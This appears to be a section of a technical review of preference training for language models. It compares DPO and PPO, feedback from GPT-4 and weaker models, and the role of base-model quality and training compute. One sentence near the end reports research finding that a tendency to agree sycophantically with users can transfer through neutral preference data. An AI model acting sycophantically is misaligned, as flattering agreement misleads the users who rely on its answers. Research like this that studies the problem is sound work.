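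The toy policy above shows why text that no comparison covers is a problem. The only comparison is between A and B, so a policy that gives A 10%, B almost nothing and C the remaining 90% fits it almost perfectly, even though A has become less likely than at the start. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO could ideally reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. In a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 although no comparison covered it. PPO's reward model also made errors on such responses, but the policy sampled them during training and the KL penalty kept their probability low.

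The programming experiments by Xu and colleagues come closest to showing a threshold. They trained Code Llama models of three sizes, and PPO received a reward only if a program passed every test. These are the percentages of problems that the models solved within five attempts:

| Problems | 7B, supervised | 7B, PPO | 13B, supervised | 13B, PPO | 34B, supervised | 34B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
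| Introductory | 30.0 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 38.6 | 44.4 |
| Interview | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 18.0 |
| Competition | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 9.1 |

In these runs, PPO did not improve the smallest model, and its benefit grew with model size. The largest model, with 34 billion parameters, benefited only with good engineering. With cruder settings, including smaller batches, PPO lowered its score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. These results are consistent with ability and engineering multiplying each other's effects, but the reward was all-or-nothing, so the pattern is a poor guide to human feedback. DPO left all three models below their supervised versions, even with fresh samples and nearly perfect labels.

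### Nine times the effect of the algorithm

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the data. They started from Tülu 2, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and trained it with both DPO and PPO on five sets of at most about 61,000 comparisons each. Before this training, the model's average score on 11 benchmarks was 56.8.

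| Comparisons | Who judged | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | Website users, by voting | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | AI models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | AI models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outscored DPO on every dataset where they compared the two, by an average of 0.7 points. Switching from the worst of these datasets to the best added 6.3 points with either algorithm, nine times PPO's average lead. Across all 14 datasets they tested with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

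The largest dataset did not give the best results. HelpSteer, with 9,270 human comparisons, gave almost the same average score as Anthropic's full set of 158,530. HelpSteer's annotators had scored qualities such as helpfulness separately, and the researchers found that data made this way tended to work better than data with one overall verdict. On UltraFeedback, averaging the separate scores beat using the overall score by 0.7 points, the same gain as switching from DPO to PPO.

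Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the PPO policy's average only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of the gain was on school mathematics. At much smaller sizes, policies that otherwise failed had worked with a larger reward model, so the 13-billion-parameter one may already have been good enough for most of these tests.

Preference training also changed some abilities much more than others. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the model's score for following instructions by 8.6 points and for truthfulness by 12.7, but none of the 14 datasets changed its score on a factual knowledge test by as much as a point. If that holds for smaller models, their manner and format should improve more than their performance on tasks that require knowledge they don't have.

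### A GPT-2 smaller than the one from 2019

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, applied DPO to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the 2019 model. On one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, supervised fine-tuning reached 89.87% accuracy, and adding DPO raised it to 90.05%. That is about 73 more correct answers on 40,430 development examples, based on one run of each method. They also used these examples to pick the best version of each model. DPO alone reached 89.46%.

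This is hardly a test of learning from preferences, because the preferred output was always the correct label and the rejected output was always the incorrect one. With two labels, the ordinary supervised loss is −log σ(m), where m is the model's log-odds for the correct label. The loss Feng and Yang print omits the starting model ρ, so it reduces to −log σ(β × m), which differs only by the factor β. The second stage therefore mostly repeated the first stage's training and had little left to improve.

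Their other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. They treated the original lines as preferred and the model's own attempts as rejected, and scored each continuation by how many short runs of letters it shared with the original. They tried three ways of building the pairs. With these, DPO raised the score by 0.19 points, 0.28 points and not at all. Scores from repeated sampling of the supervised model varied by about 0.28 points, roughly as much as the largest gain. The training sets had between 65 and 325 pairs, far below the roughly 2,000 that reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

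Feng and Yang suggest that preference tuning works only when the model and the dataset are large enough. That may be true, but they tested only one model size, and having too few preference pairs would explain the sonnet results equally well. They also scored the sonnets by letter overlap with Shakespeare instead of having people judge them, which is a strange way to measure quality for a method meant to make people like a text more.

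*MedLLM*, the medical model with 0.1 billion parameters, had many more training examples, up to about 211,000 for one benchmark. DPO increased the average gap between the log probabilities of right and wrong answers from 0.10 to 0.54, but accuracy on the three benchmarks with training data rose by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. On questions modeled on the American medical licensing exam, it rose from 26.6% to 28.1%, where guessing gives 25%.

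The gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers can grow without much change in accuracy. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and its closest rival 35%, widening the difference to 60% and 20% doesn't improve accuracy, because the right answer already ranked first. Accuracy improves only when the right answer moves ahead of a wrong one that had ranked first, and on an unfamiliar question that usually takes knowledge. The comparisons came from answer keys, so bad labeling can't explain the result. The result is reasonable evidence that DPO can't make up for missing medical knowledge in a model this small, but writing a clear summary of a post requires much less stored knowledge than passing a medical exam.

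### Settings that suit one size and fail at another

DPO has fewer settings than PPO, but its results depend heavily on them. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and β on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings improved on the supervised model by 176 Elo points, equivalent to a 73% win rate. The worst settings scored 295 points below the best and left the model worse than its supervised version.

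The best settings also depended on model size. Across all 11 benchmarks that Mahadik and colleagues used, the best learning rate was 4 millionths for the smallest model and 8 millionths, the highest they tried, at 1.7 billion parameters. It fell to 2 millionths at 4 billion, 1 millionth at 8 billion and 0.4 millionths at 14 billion. They tested nine combinations of settings at every size, and the best at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion. On tests of conversation, the rankings of these combinations for the two smallest models were negatively correlated with those for the three largest.

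Using the same settings at every size could therefore hide a real threshold as well as create a false one. Settings tuned separately for each size also need to be retuned if the data changes. When the researchers switched to UltraFeedback, the settings that had been best at 8 billion and 14 billion parameters became the worst of the nine tested.

Small models are also harder to evaluate. Two AI judges ranked the nine combinations almost identically for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.90 or more, but at 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27. Mahadik and colleagues think the smallest model's answers may have been too similar to tell apart reliably. At that size, the settings with the lowest loss on new comparisons gave the worst results in conversation. A small measured benefit at 0.6 billion parameters may therefore partly reflect poor settings or an unreliable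 judge.

### An easier method with the same labels

DPO shows that language models can learn from human comparisons without elaborate reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the engineering explanation, because finding a simpler loss improves the method and leaves the base model unchanged. If DPO had been available in 2019, OpenAI could have avoided PPO's instability, the shared value network and the bug that flipped the sign of the reward.

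Direct preference optimization (DPO) would probably not have fixed the 2019 summaries. Like a reward model, it learns from human labels, and the 2019 labelers preferred copied sentences, so DPO would have made copying more likely. Standard DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the 2019 summarizers did better with new comparisons collected during training.

Ability still matters with DPO, but the model being trained doesn't have to produce the good answers itself, as a weak policy must with PPO. The answers can come from anywhere. Anthropic's comparisons, for example, were almost all between replies from models with 52 billion parameters. The Pythia model that did well on them was about one-nineteenth that size, and before DPO it had been trained to imitate the preferred replies, so it learned from text that it probably couldn't have written. Later projects had stronger models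 make the judgments as well.

A more direct test would be to train the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with DPO on the carefully collected summary comparisons from 2020. Rafailov and colleagues used both the model and the comparisons, but in separate experiments.

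## Feedback and examples from stronger models

Since 2023, developers of small open models have often replaced human judgments with distilled feedback, which is comparisons, scores or example answers that a stronger model produces for training a weaker one. Some of the resulting assistants are very good for their size. Their success isn't clear evidence against a capability threshold, because it may be possible only with feedback from a much more capable model.

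### GPT-4 as the labeler

A strong model can replace people in writing the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and in judging candidate answers to produce comparisons. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 mainly as a judge in *UltraFeedback*. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they randomly picked four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from 7-billion-parameter chatbots to GPT-4 itself, and had each write an answer. The pool included weak and strong members of the same model families, so that a family's writing style would not give away the quality of an answer.

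GPT-4 then received all four answers at once. It scored each from 1 to 5 on following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. Each pair of answers with different average scores gives one comparison, so averages of 4.5, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.5 give five comparisons and one tie. The dataset has 340,025 comparisons, about five times as many as OpenAI collected from people for its 2020 summarizers.

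To check the labels, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers. Ties were possible, so random choices would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, and any two students agreed between 55% and 58% of the time. GPT-4 therefore matched a student's judgments about as well as another student did. It agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time.

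A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted people's choices in four other datasets 66.8% of the time. Adding human comparisons to its training raised this to 71.0%. Accuracy improved on the three datasets that had supplied some of those comparisons but hardly changed on the fourth. GPT-4's scores evidently reflected much of what people want in general, but less of what a particular group of labelers wanted.

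Cui and colleagues used the combined reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter assistant with PPO. Its average win rate against two OpenAI models, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average score on ordinary benchmarks rose by only one point.

### How Zephyr was built

Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face released in 2023, used distilled feedback at both points and no new human labels. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model, on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. The resulting model tended to get capital letters wrong and to reply that it had no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers corrected the capitals in the dialogues, filtered out unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

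Next they made one comparison from each of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts. They used the answer with the highest average score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, instead of always using the worst, to keep the comparisons varied and difficult. Finally they trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

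Tunstall and colleagues also left out or replaced individual training stages. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's replies in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an instruction-tuned GPT-3.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Imitating GPT-3.5's dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
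| Then imitating UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Instead, one pass of DPO after the dialogues | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Instead, three passes of DPO after the dialogues (Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Without the dialogues, the model did not properly learn the format of a conversation and added strings of formatting markers after its answers. Most of what made it a usable assistant came from imitating GPT-3.5. One pass of DPO then raised its MT-Bench score, but the gain on AlpacaEval was smaller than the margin of error. Three passes raised both scores. Training the model to imitate the top-rated answers made it worse, but using DPO to contrast those answers with lower-rated ones improved it.

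Zephyr's MT-Bench score was the highest of any open 7-billion-parameter model at the time. It was also higher than that of Llama 2 Chat (6.86), a model ten times the size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. GPT-4 scored higher still, at 8.99, and Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and programming.

GPT-4 both supplied Zephyr's training scores and graded the two tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favors long answers and models distilled from it. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on their own assistant with people's. The assistant's average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge and 64.3% with people, but on one of the three sets of prompts it was 61% with GPT-4 and only 46% with people. Zephyr's exact scores are therefore less reliable than the broad result.

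That result is weak evidence about a threshold near GPT-2's ability, because Mistral 7B had nine times as many parameters as the 2019 model and matched much larger models of its day on many benchmarks. Zephyr does show that careful use of distilled feedback could make up for a tenfold difference in size, at least in conversation. The recipe is still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centered open models, describes DPO on answers that a frontier model had judged, and reports that this improved instruction following in both English and Arabic.

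### Does the threshold move to the judge?

The obvious objection to counting Zephyr as a success for small models is that the required ability is in the teacher model. On this view, distilled feedback only moves the capability threshold from the model in training to the model that judges it.

A Google study supports the objection in part. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had PaLM 2 models of three sizes compare summaries of Reddit posts, and checked the models' choices against those of OpenAI's labelers from 2020. The smallest model agreed with the labelers 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. The smallest was not far above the 50% that guessing would give, while the largest did about as well as one of OpenAI's trained labelers, though the test used only pairs on which the human labelers had been confident.

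Reinforcement learning from the largest model's comparisons worked as well as RLHF. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human comparisons. The two policies tied when evaluators compared them directly.

But Lee and colleagues also used a labeler no larger than the policy, the smallest PaLM 2. The resulting policy still beat the supervised model 68% of the time, and chance could explain the difference between 68% and 71%. The difference was this small even though the agreement rates imply, by the formula for random errors given earlier, that one of the largest model's labels is worth nearly five of the smallest model's. Random mistakes partly cancel in training, as they probably did with the labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

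The small labeler also made an error that would not have canceled out by itself. It tended to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, more than the larger labelers did. Lee and colleagues therefore showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes another way to engineer around a weak labeler, in which a 13-billion-parameter chatbot answers the request itself, then uses its answer as a reference for criticizing the others. For summaries, however, better prompting helped less than a larger labeler. The best prompt Lee and colleagues found raised the largest labeler's agreement by 1.9 points over a basic one, while going from the smallest labeler to the largest added 15.3.

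The clearest counterexample to the objection comes from their experiment on helpful dialogue. The labeler and the starting policy were the same model, with the same parameters. During training, the labeler scored the policy's replies from 1 to 10, and those scores were the reward. Evaluators preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. No stronger model took part in that stage, so the benefit must have come from a judging ability that the model already had. But this was a 2023 model that Google had already taught to follow instructions. GPT-2 could hardly have followed the scoring prompt, so a model almost certainly has to reach some threshold of capability before it can judge itself, and that threshold is probably higher than any threshold for learning from people.

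The objection also matters less for the events of 2019 than it seems to, because the judges in human-feedback training were people, who were already capable. A careful person could tell in 2019 which of two summaries was accurate. GPT-4's advantage over a hurried contractor is that it applies long instructions to every answer at low cost. Lee and colleagues estimate that a model's labels are more than ten times cheaper than people's. Cheap and consistent labels are an engineering gain. They became available only because somebody had trained a far more capable model, but in principle someone with enough money could have bought similar labels earlier.

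### Feedback that made up for weak examples

Even when feedback from a stronger model helps, it may not be the best use of that model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that projects like Zephyr took example answers from GPT-3.5 and judgments from the stronger GPT-4. They suspected that the feedback mostly made up for the weaker examples.

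"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" trained several open base models on the same set of user requests. In the usual arrangement, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then learned by DPO from GPT-4's judgments on the other 90%. For most base models, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the requests. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers to all the requests, without any feedback, did as well as those trained the usual way or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and judged, its feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

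The test should have favored feedback, because the same model with the same prompt judged both the training pairs and the final answers. Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Training on judged pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but copying the teacher improves it more, because those pairs contain almost no answers as good as the teacher's.

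They caution against applying this to human feedback, because people asked to write thousands of answers often write worse ones than the ones they would pick in a comparison. Weak examples may also explain some of RLHF's early lead over supervised fine-tuning in OpenAI's summarization work.

One of their experiments points to the base model instead. GPT-4's feedback barely helped Llama 7B, while it helped Mistral 7B a good deal. To find out whether Llama's poor answers had made its comparisons uninformative, Sharma and colleagues swapped the two models' comparison data. These are the AlpacaEval win rates after training:

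| Model in training | Comparisons of Llama 7B's answers | Comparisons of Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data made a difference of 2.6 points, while changing the model made a difference of 23.5 points. Since the models are the same size, they probably learned differently from feedback because of their original training. This is some of the better evidence that a more capable base model benefits more from feedback, but it isn't conclusive. In their other experiments, each pair contained one answer from a model and one from the teacher. If these pairs did too, changing the data changed only half of the text. The models may also need different training settings. Zheng and colleagues did improve a Llama-based model of this size with human feedback, after retuning PPO.

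### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether small models could acquire a strong teacher's abilities by imitating it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT.

The results looked impressive at first. The base models had often ignored instructions, while the fine-tuned ones stayed on task. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than the base models, and sometimes did worse. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

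The models had learned ChatGPT's style. Plain LLaMA gave a list 13% of the time when ChatGPT did, while the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 98% of that imitator's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57% of plain LLaMA's. In one example, the imitator explained a reinforcement learning method with an introduction, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong. The crowdworkers, who were not experts, often missed such errors.

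Training on more conversations didn't help much, but using a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that open developers should work on better base models, which is a version of the capability explanation. However, they used only supervised fine-tuning, and they mention that feedback from the stronger model might have worked better.

Their results on a narrow task are more encouraging for small models. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the trivia test. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, most of the way to ChatGPT's. So a weak model can gain some content from a strong teacher when the training concentrates on one task. Summarization is also a single task and requires little outside knowledge, so the failure of broad imitation doesn't rule out that the 2019 model could have learned to summarize.

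Reasoning models learn more than style from imitation. In 2025, the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reports both found that small models reasoned better after learning from a stronger model's output than after direct reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that a small model can follow a long solution that it would almost never find by trial and error. A model that does poorly with direct reinforcement learning may therefore be capable of the reasoning but bad at exploring. Both projects rewarded correct answers, though, so their results may not apply to training on human comparisons.

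### Two weak models can improve a stronger one

The strongest evidence that the ability does not come from the teacher is a set of experiments without a strong teacher. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The usual preference data for this model came from a pool of strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the judging cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced all this with two small models from the same family and always labeled the larger one's answer as better, without reading either.

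The figures are average scores on 11 benchmarks. Tülu's score before this training was 57.2.

| Preferred answers from | That model's score | Rejected answers from | That model's score | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 45.8 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 55.5 | Llama 3.2, 1B | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 57.5 | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 45.8 | 63.4 |
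| Strong models, judged by GPT-4o | – | The same models | – | 63.0 |

Training on answers from the best pair of weak models worked as well as training on the expensive data. Preferring the larger model's answer was a good rule, since GPT-4o's judgments matched it on 80.5% of those pairs. Imitating the preferred answers did not work as a substitute, because supervised fine-tuning on a Qwen model's answers improved Tülu only if that Qwen model was stronger than Tülu.

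The best pair included the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, which was slightly ahead of Tülu on average and far ahead in mathematics. On a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2. Tülu rose to 42.6 after training, but some of that gain may have come simply from learning from a model that was better at mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen gives clearer evidence. It scored 66.2 on school mathematics problems, well below Tülu's 76.0, yet training Tülu to prefer its answers to those of a still weaker model raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

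### Why a difference can be enough

An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how this can happen. They took a model whose answers averaged 5.9 bold headings and used pairs of answers in which the preferred one had three headings and the rejected one had two. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average to 4.4. Training it on the pairs with DPO raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When DPO was run with the preference reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed.

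Imitating an answer with three headings teaches a model that already uses six to use fewer, whereas a comparison that favors more headings can still teach it to use more. Flaws that both answers share cancel out, since they don't distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. But the pairs don't set a limit, so the model can overshoot, as it did when it reached 81 headings. Similarly, the 2019 labelers' preferences pushed their summarizer toward copying, until its summaries were almost entirely copied.

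Geng and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple classifier. Its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. Let a be this number for the student, c for the stronger teacher and r for the weaker one. When there are enough parameters and the training stops in time, the student improves with high probability if

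(c − r)(1 − a²) > a × s

The quantity s measures how much more closely the student's errors resemble the stronger teacher's than the weaker teacher's. If s is large, training toward the stronger teacher reinforces the student's own mistakes. Suppose a is 0.8, c is 0.5 and r is 0.2, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 56%. The left side is 0.3 × 0.36, or 0.108, so the student improves as long as s is below 0.135. With very many parameters, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so s is close to zero. The condition can be met even when both teachers are worse than the student, but it becomes harder to meet as the student approaches perfection, because 1 − a² shrinks.

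Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably related, and the proof helps explain the results but doesn't guarantee them. Not every difference between models helped. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the difference in quality grew to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings made Tülu worse. Both took the preferred answers from the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, and the rejected answers from models that were nearly as good. The researchers suspect that DPO had lowered the probability of answers better than Tülu's own.

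Delta learning weakens the claim that the capability threshold merely moves from the trained model to the judge, because it chose the preferred answers by the size of the model that wrote them. But if a model improves beyond both its teachers, it must already have had the extra ability. That is easier to believe of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, fine-tuned on answers from people and GPT-4o, than of GPT-2.

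### Contrast in recent open models

Olmo 3, an open model family with 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, combines GPT-judged comparisons with delta learning, which chooses pairs by model size. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers first tried to improve their older comparison data by having better models write the answers. This brought no gain, probably because the answers had all become so good that the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. The developers then put weak models back into the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one, according to the RLHF Book slides *from research to practice*. The new pairs clearly outperformed the old data. Pairs chosen by model size improved different skills from GPT-judged pairs, so the developers used both.

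The same data can fail on another model for technical reasons. The developers of Instella-MoE used Olmo 3's pairs, which contrast reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters and uses a mechanism to spread the work evenly. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that DPO at first made the model less accurate, though the same recipe had not harmed a conventional model. After the developers switched off the balancing mechanism during DPO, the training made answers more helpful without damaging reasoning.

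Contrasting pairs can also teach things nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can pass to the trained model even through neutral data.

For very small models, the choice of answer pairs seems to matter a lot. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested a Qwen2 assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, which averaged 40.2% on seven benchmarks. Training it to prefer the answers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over those of a 0.6-billion-parameter one raised the average by only 0.2 points, and a similar pairing of Olmo models raised it by 1.3. But a mixed dataset designed for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model raised the average by 3.2 points, and the score on a test of following precise instructions by 9.2.

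## One recipe on different base models

When Sharma and colleagues gave the same feedback to Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, Mistral performed much better, although the two models are the same size. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with more models, changing the base model while keeping the training recipe fixed and the size roughly equal. This helps to separate a model's ability from its number of parameters.

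### The same instructions on four models

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same mixture of instructions and answers. People wrote some of the answers and OpenAI's models wrote the rest.

| Base model | Parameters | Original training text (tokens) | AlpacaEval | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
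| OPT | 6.7 billion | 180 billion | 25.9% | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 23.5% | 26.2 |
| LLaMA | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 48.6% | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 | 6.7 billion | 2 trillion | 57.3% | 45.7 |

After identical fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored twice as high as OPT on an average of AlpacaEval and tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and programming. Wang and colleagues think this is mostly because the LLaMA models were trained on more text, though better text may also have helped.

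However, fine-tuning improved Llama 2 no more than it improved LLaMA. On the five tests other than AlpacaEval, it raised LLaMA's average from 26.7 to 36.2, a gain of 9.5 points, and Llama 2's from 34.2 to 43.4, a gain of 9.2 points. Llama 2's higher final score was therefore due to its higher starting score. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, gained only 1.6 points.

The choice of fine-tuning data made as much difference as the choice of base model. Wang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 12 datasets and two mixtures, and its average score ranged from 20.9 to 45.2. That 24.3-point range is close to the 23.5-point gap between OPT and Llama 2. Both differences depend on how bad the worst option was, so they can't establish which factor matters more in general.

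In another comparison, the more capable model gained more. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) on the same instruction data. Average scores on 12 general benchmarks rose by 6.6 points for Llama and 4.5 for SmolLM2. The models differ in size as well as in their original training. Both experiments used only supervised fine-tuning.

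### The same comparisons on different models

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with preference data in *KTO*. They trained Pythia models (1.4 billion to 12 billion parameters) and LLaMA models (7 billion to 30 billion) on the same set of comparisons. GPT-4 then compared the models' replies with preferred replies from the data. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, preference training added virtually nothing to supervised fine-tuning. Only LLaMA 13B and 30B matched the preferred replies. Pythia 12B did not, although it is nearly as big as LLaMA 13B.

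Other results contradict the apparent threshold in ability just below LLaMA 13B. Rafailov and colleagues had already used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4 preferred its replies to the chosen replies in its training data. They trained it on Anthropic's comparisons, which Ethayarajh and colleagues also included in their mixture. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same settings at every size, but Mahadik and colleagues later found that the best learning rate for DPO could differ twentyfold between sizes. During the supervised stage, Ethayarajh and colleagues had also trained their models to imitate some of the preferred replies, which left less to learn from the comparisons. They expected larger gains from better base models or from supervised data less similar to the comparisons.

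*SimPO* (2024) found clear gains at about the model size where Ethayarajh and colleagues had found almost none. It applied Zephyr's recipe to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, training them first on GPT-3.5's dialogues and then on GPT-4's comparisons, with carefully tuned settings. The figures are win rates against versions of GPT-4, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2, supervised | AlpacaEval 2, after DPO | Arena-Hard, supervised | Arena-Hard, after DPO |
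|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.4% | 15.1% | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2% | 18.2% | 3.3% | 15.9% |

Llama 3 gained more percentage points on both tests. But win rates against strong opponents can mislead, so it is better to convert each one to the score difference that the reward-model formula implies, log(win rate / loss rate). On this scale, Llama 3 still gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (1.2 versus 0.7), but Mistral gained more on Arena-Hard (2.2 versus 1.7). Both models clearly benefited from DPO, but it is unclear which benefited more.

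Developers have also reused whole recipes on new base models. The recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), all three stages "easily translate" to the OLMo 2 models, although the developers adjusted the settings and some of the data. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) describes using the Tülu settings for supervised fine-tuning and DPO on Moxin, another open 7-billion-parameter model. A good recipe can therefore work on more than one base model, but these models are all modern, so the results are little evidence of whether it would work on a model like GPT-2.

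### Why parameter count misleads

A rough measure of how much training a base model received is the number of arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to compute how to update them. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. This agrees with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that Ouyang and colleagues reported.

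Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was trained on all of them, its training took 5.4 × 10²² operations, about a sixth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which is 350 times larger. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B, a larger and newer model, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens.

| Base model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (× 10²¹) |
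|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's smaller summarizer of 2020 | 1.3 billion | Up to 300 billion | 2.3 |
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 54 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 315 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1,728 |

The smallest Qwen2.5 model has less than half as many parameters as the summarizer that succeeded in 2020, but it took at least 23 times as much compute to train. Qwen 3 8B took more than five times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

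Compute doesn't translate directly into ability either, because a very small model gains less and less from additional text. The smallest Qwen2.5 scores slightly higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Alibaba reports about 48% for Qwen, and the exam's creators measured about 44% for GPT-3. On HellaSwag, the common-sense test of how a scene continues, the small Qwen scores far lower, at about 52%, compared with about 79% for GPT-3. Qwen's training text may also have included more material resembling MMLU, or even some of its questions.

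Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several old and new base models under the same conditions. On HellaSwag, Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%, and the largest GPT-2, with 1.55 billion parameters, scored 48.8%. They also trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, only on English text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 36.1%, well below the GPT-2 about a fifth of its size.

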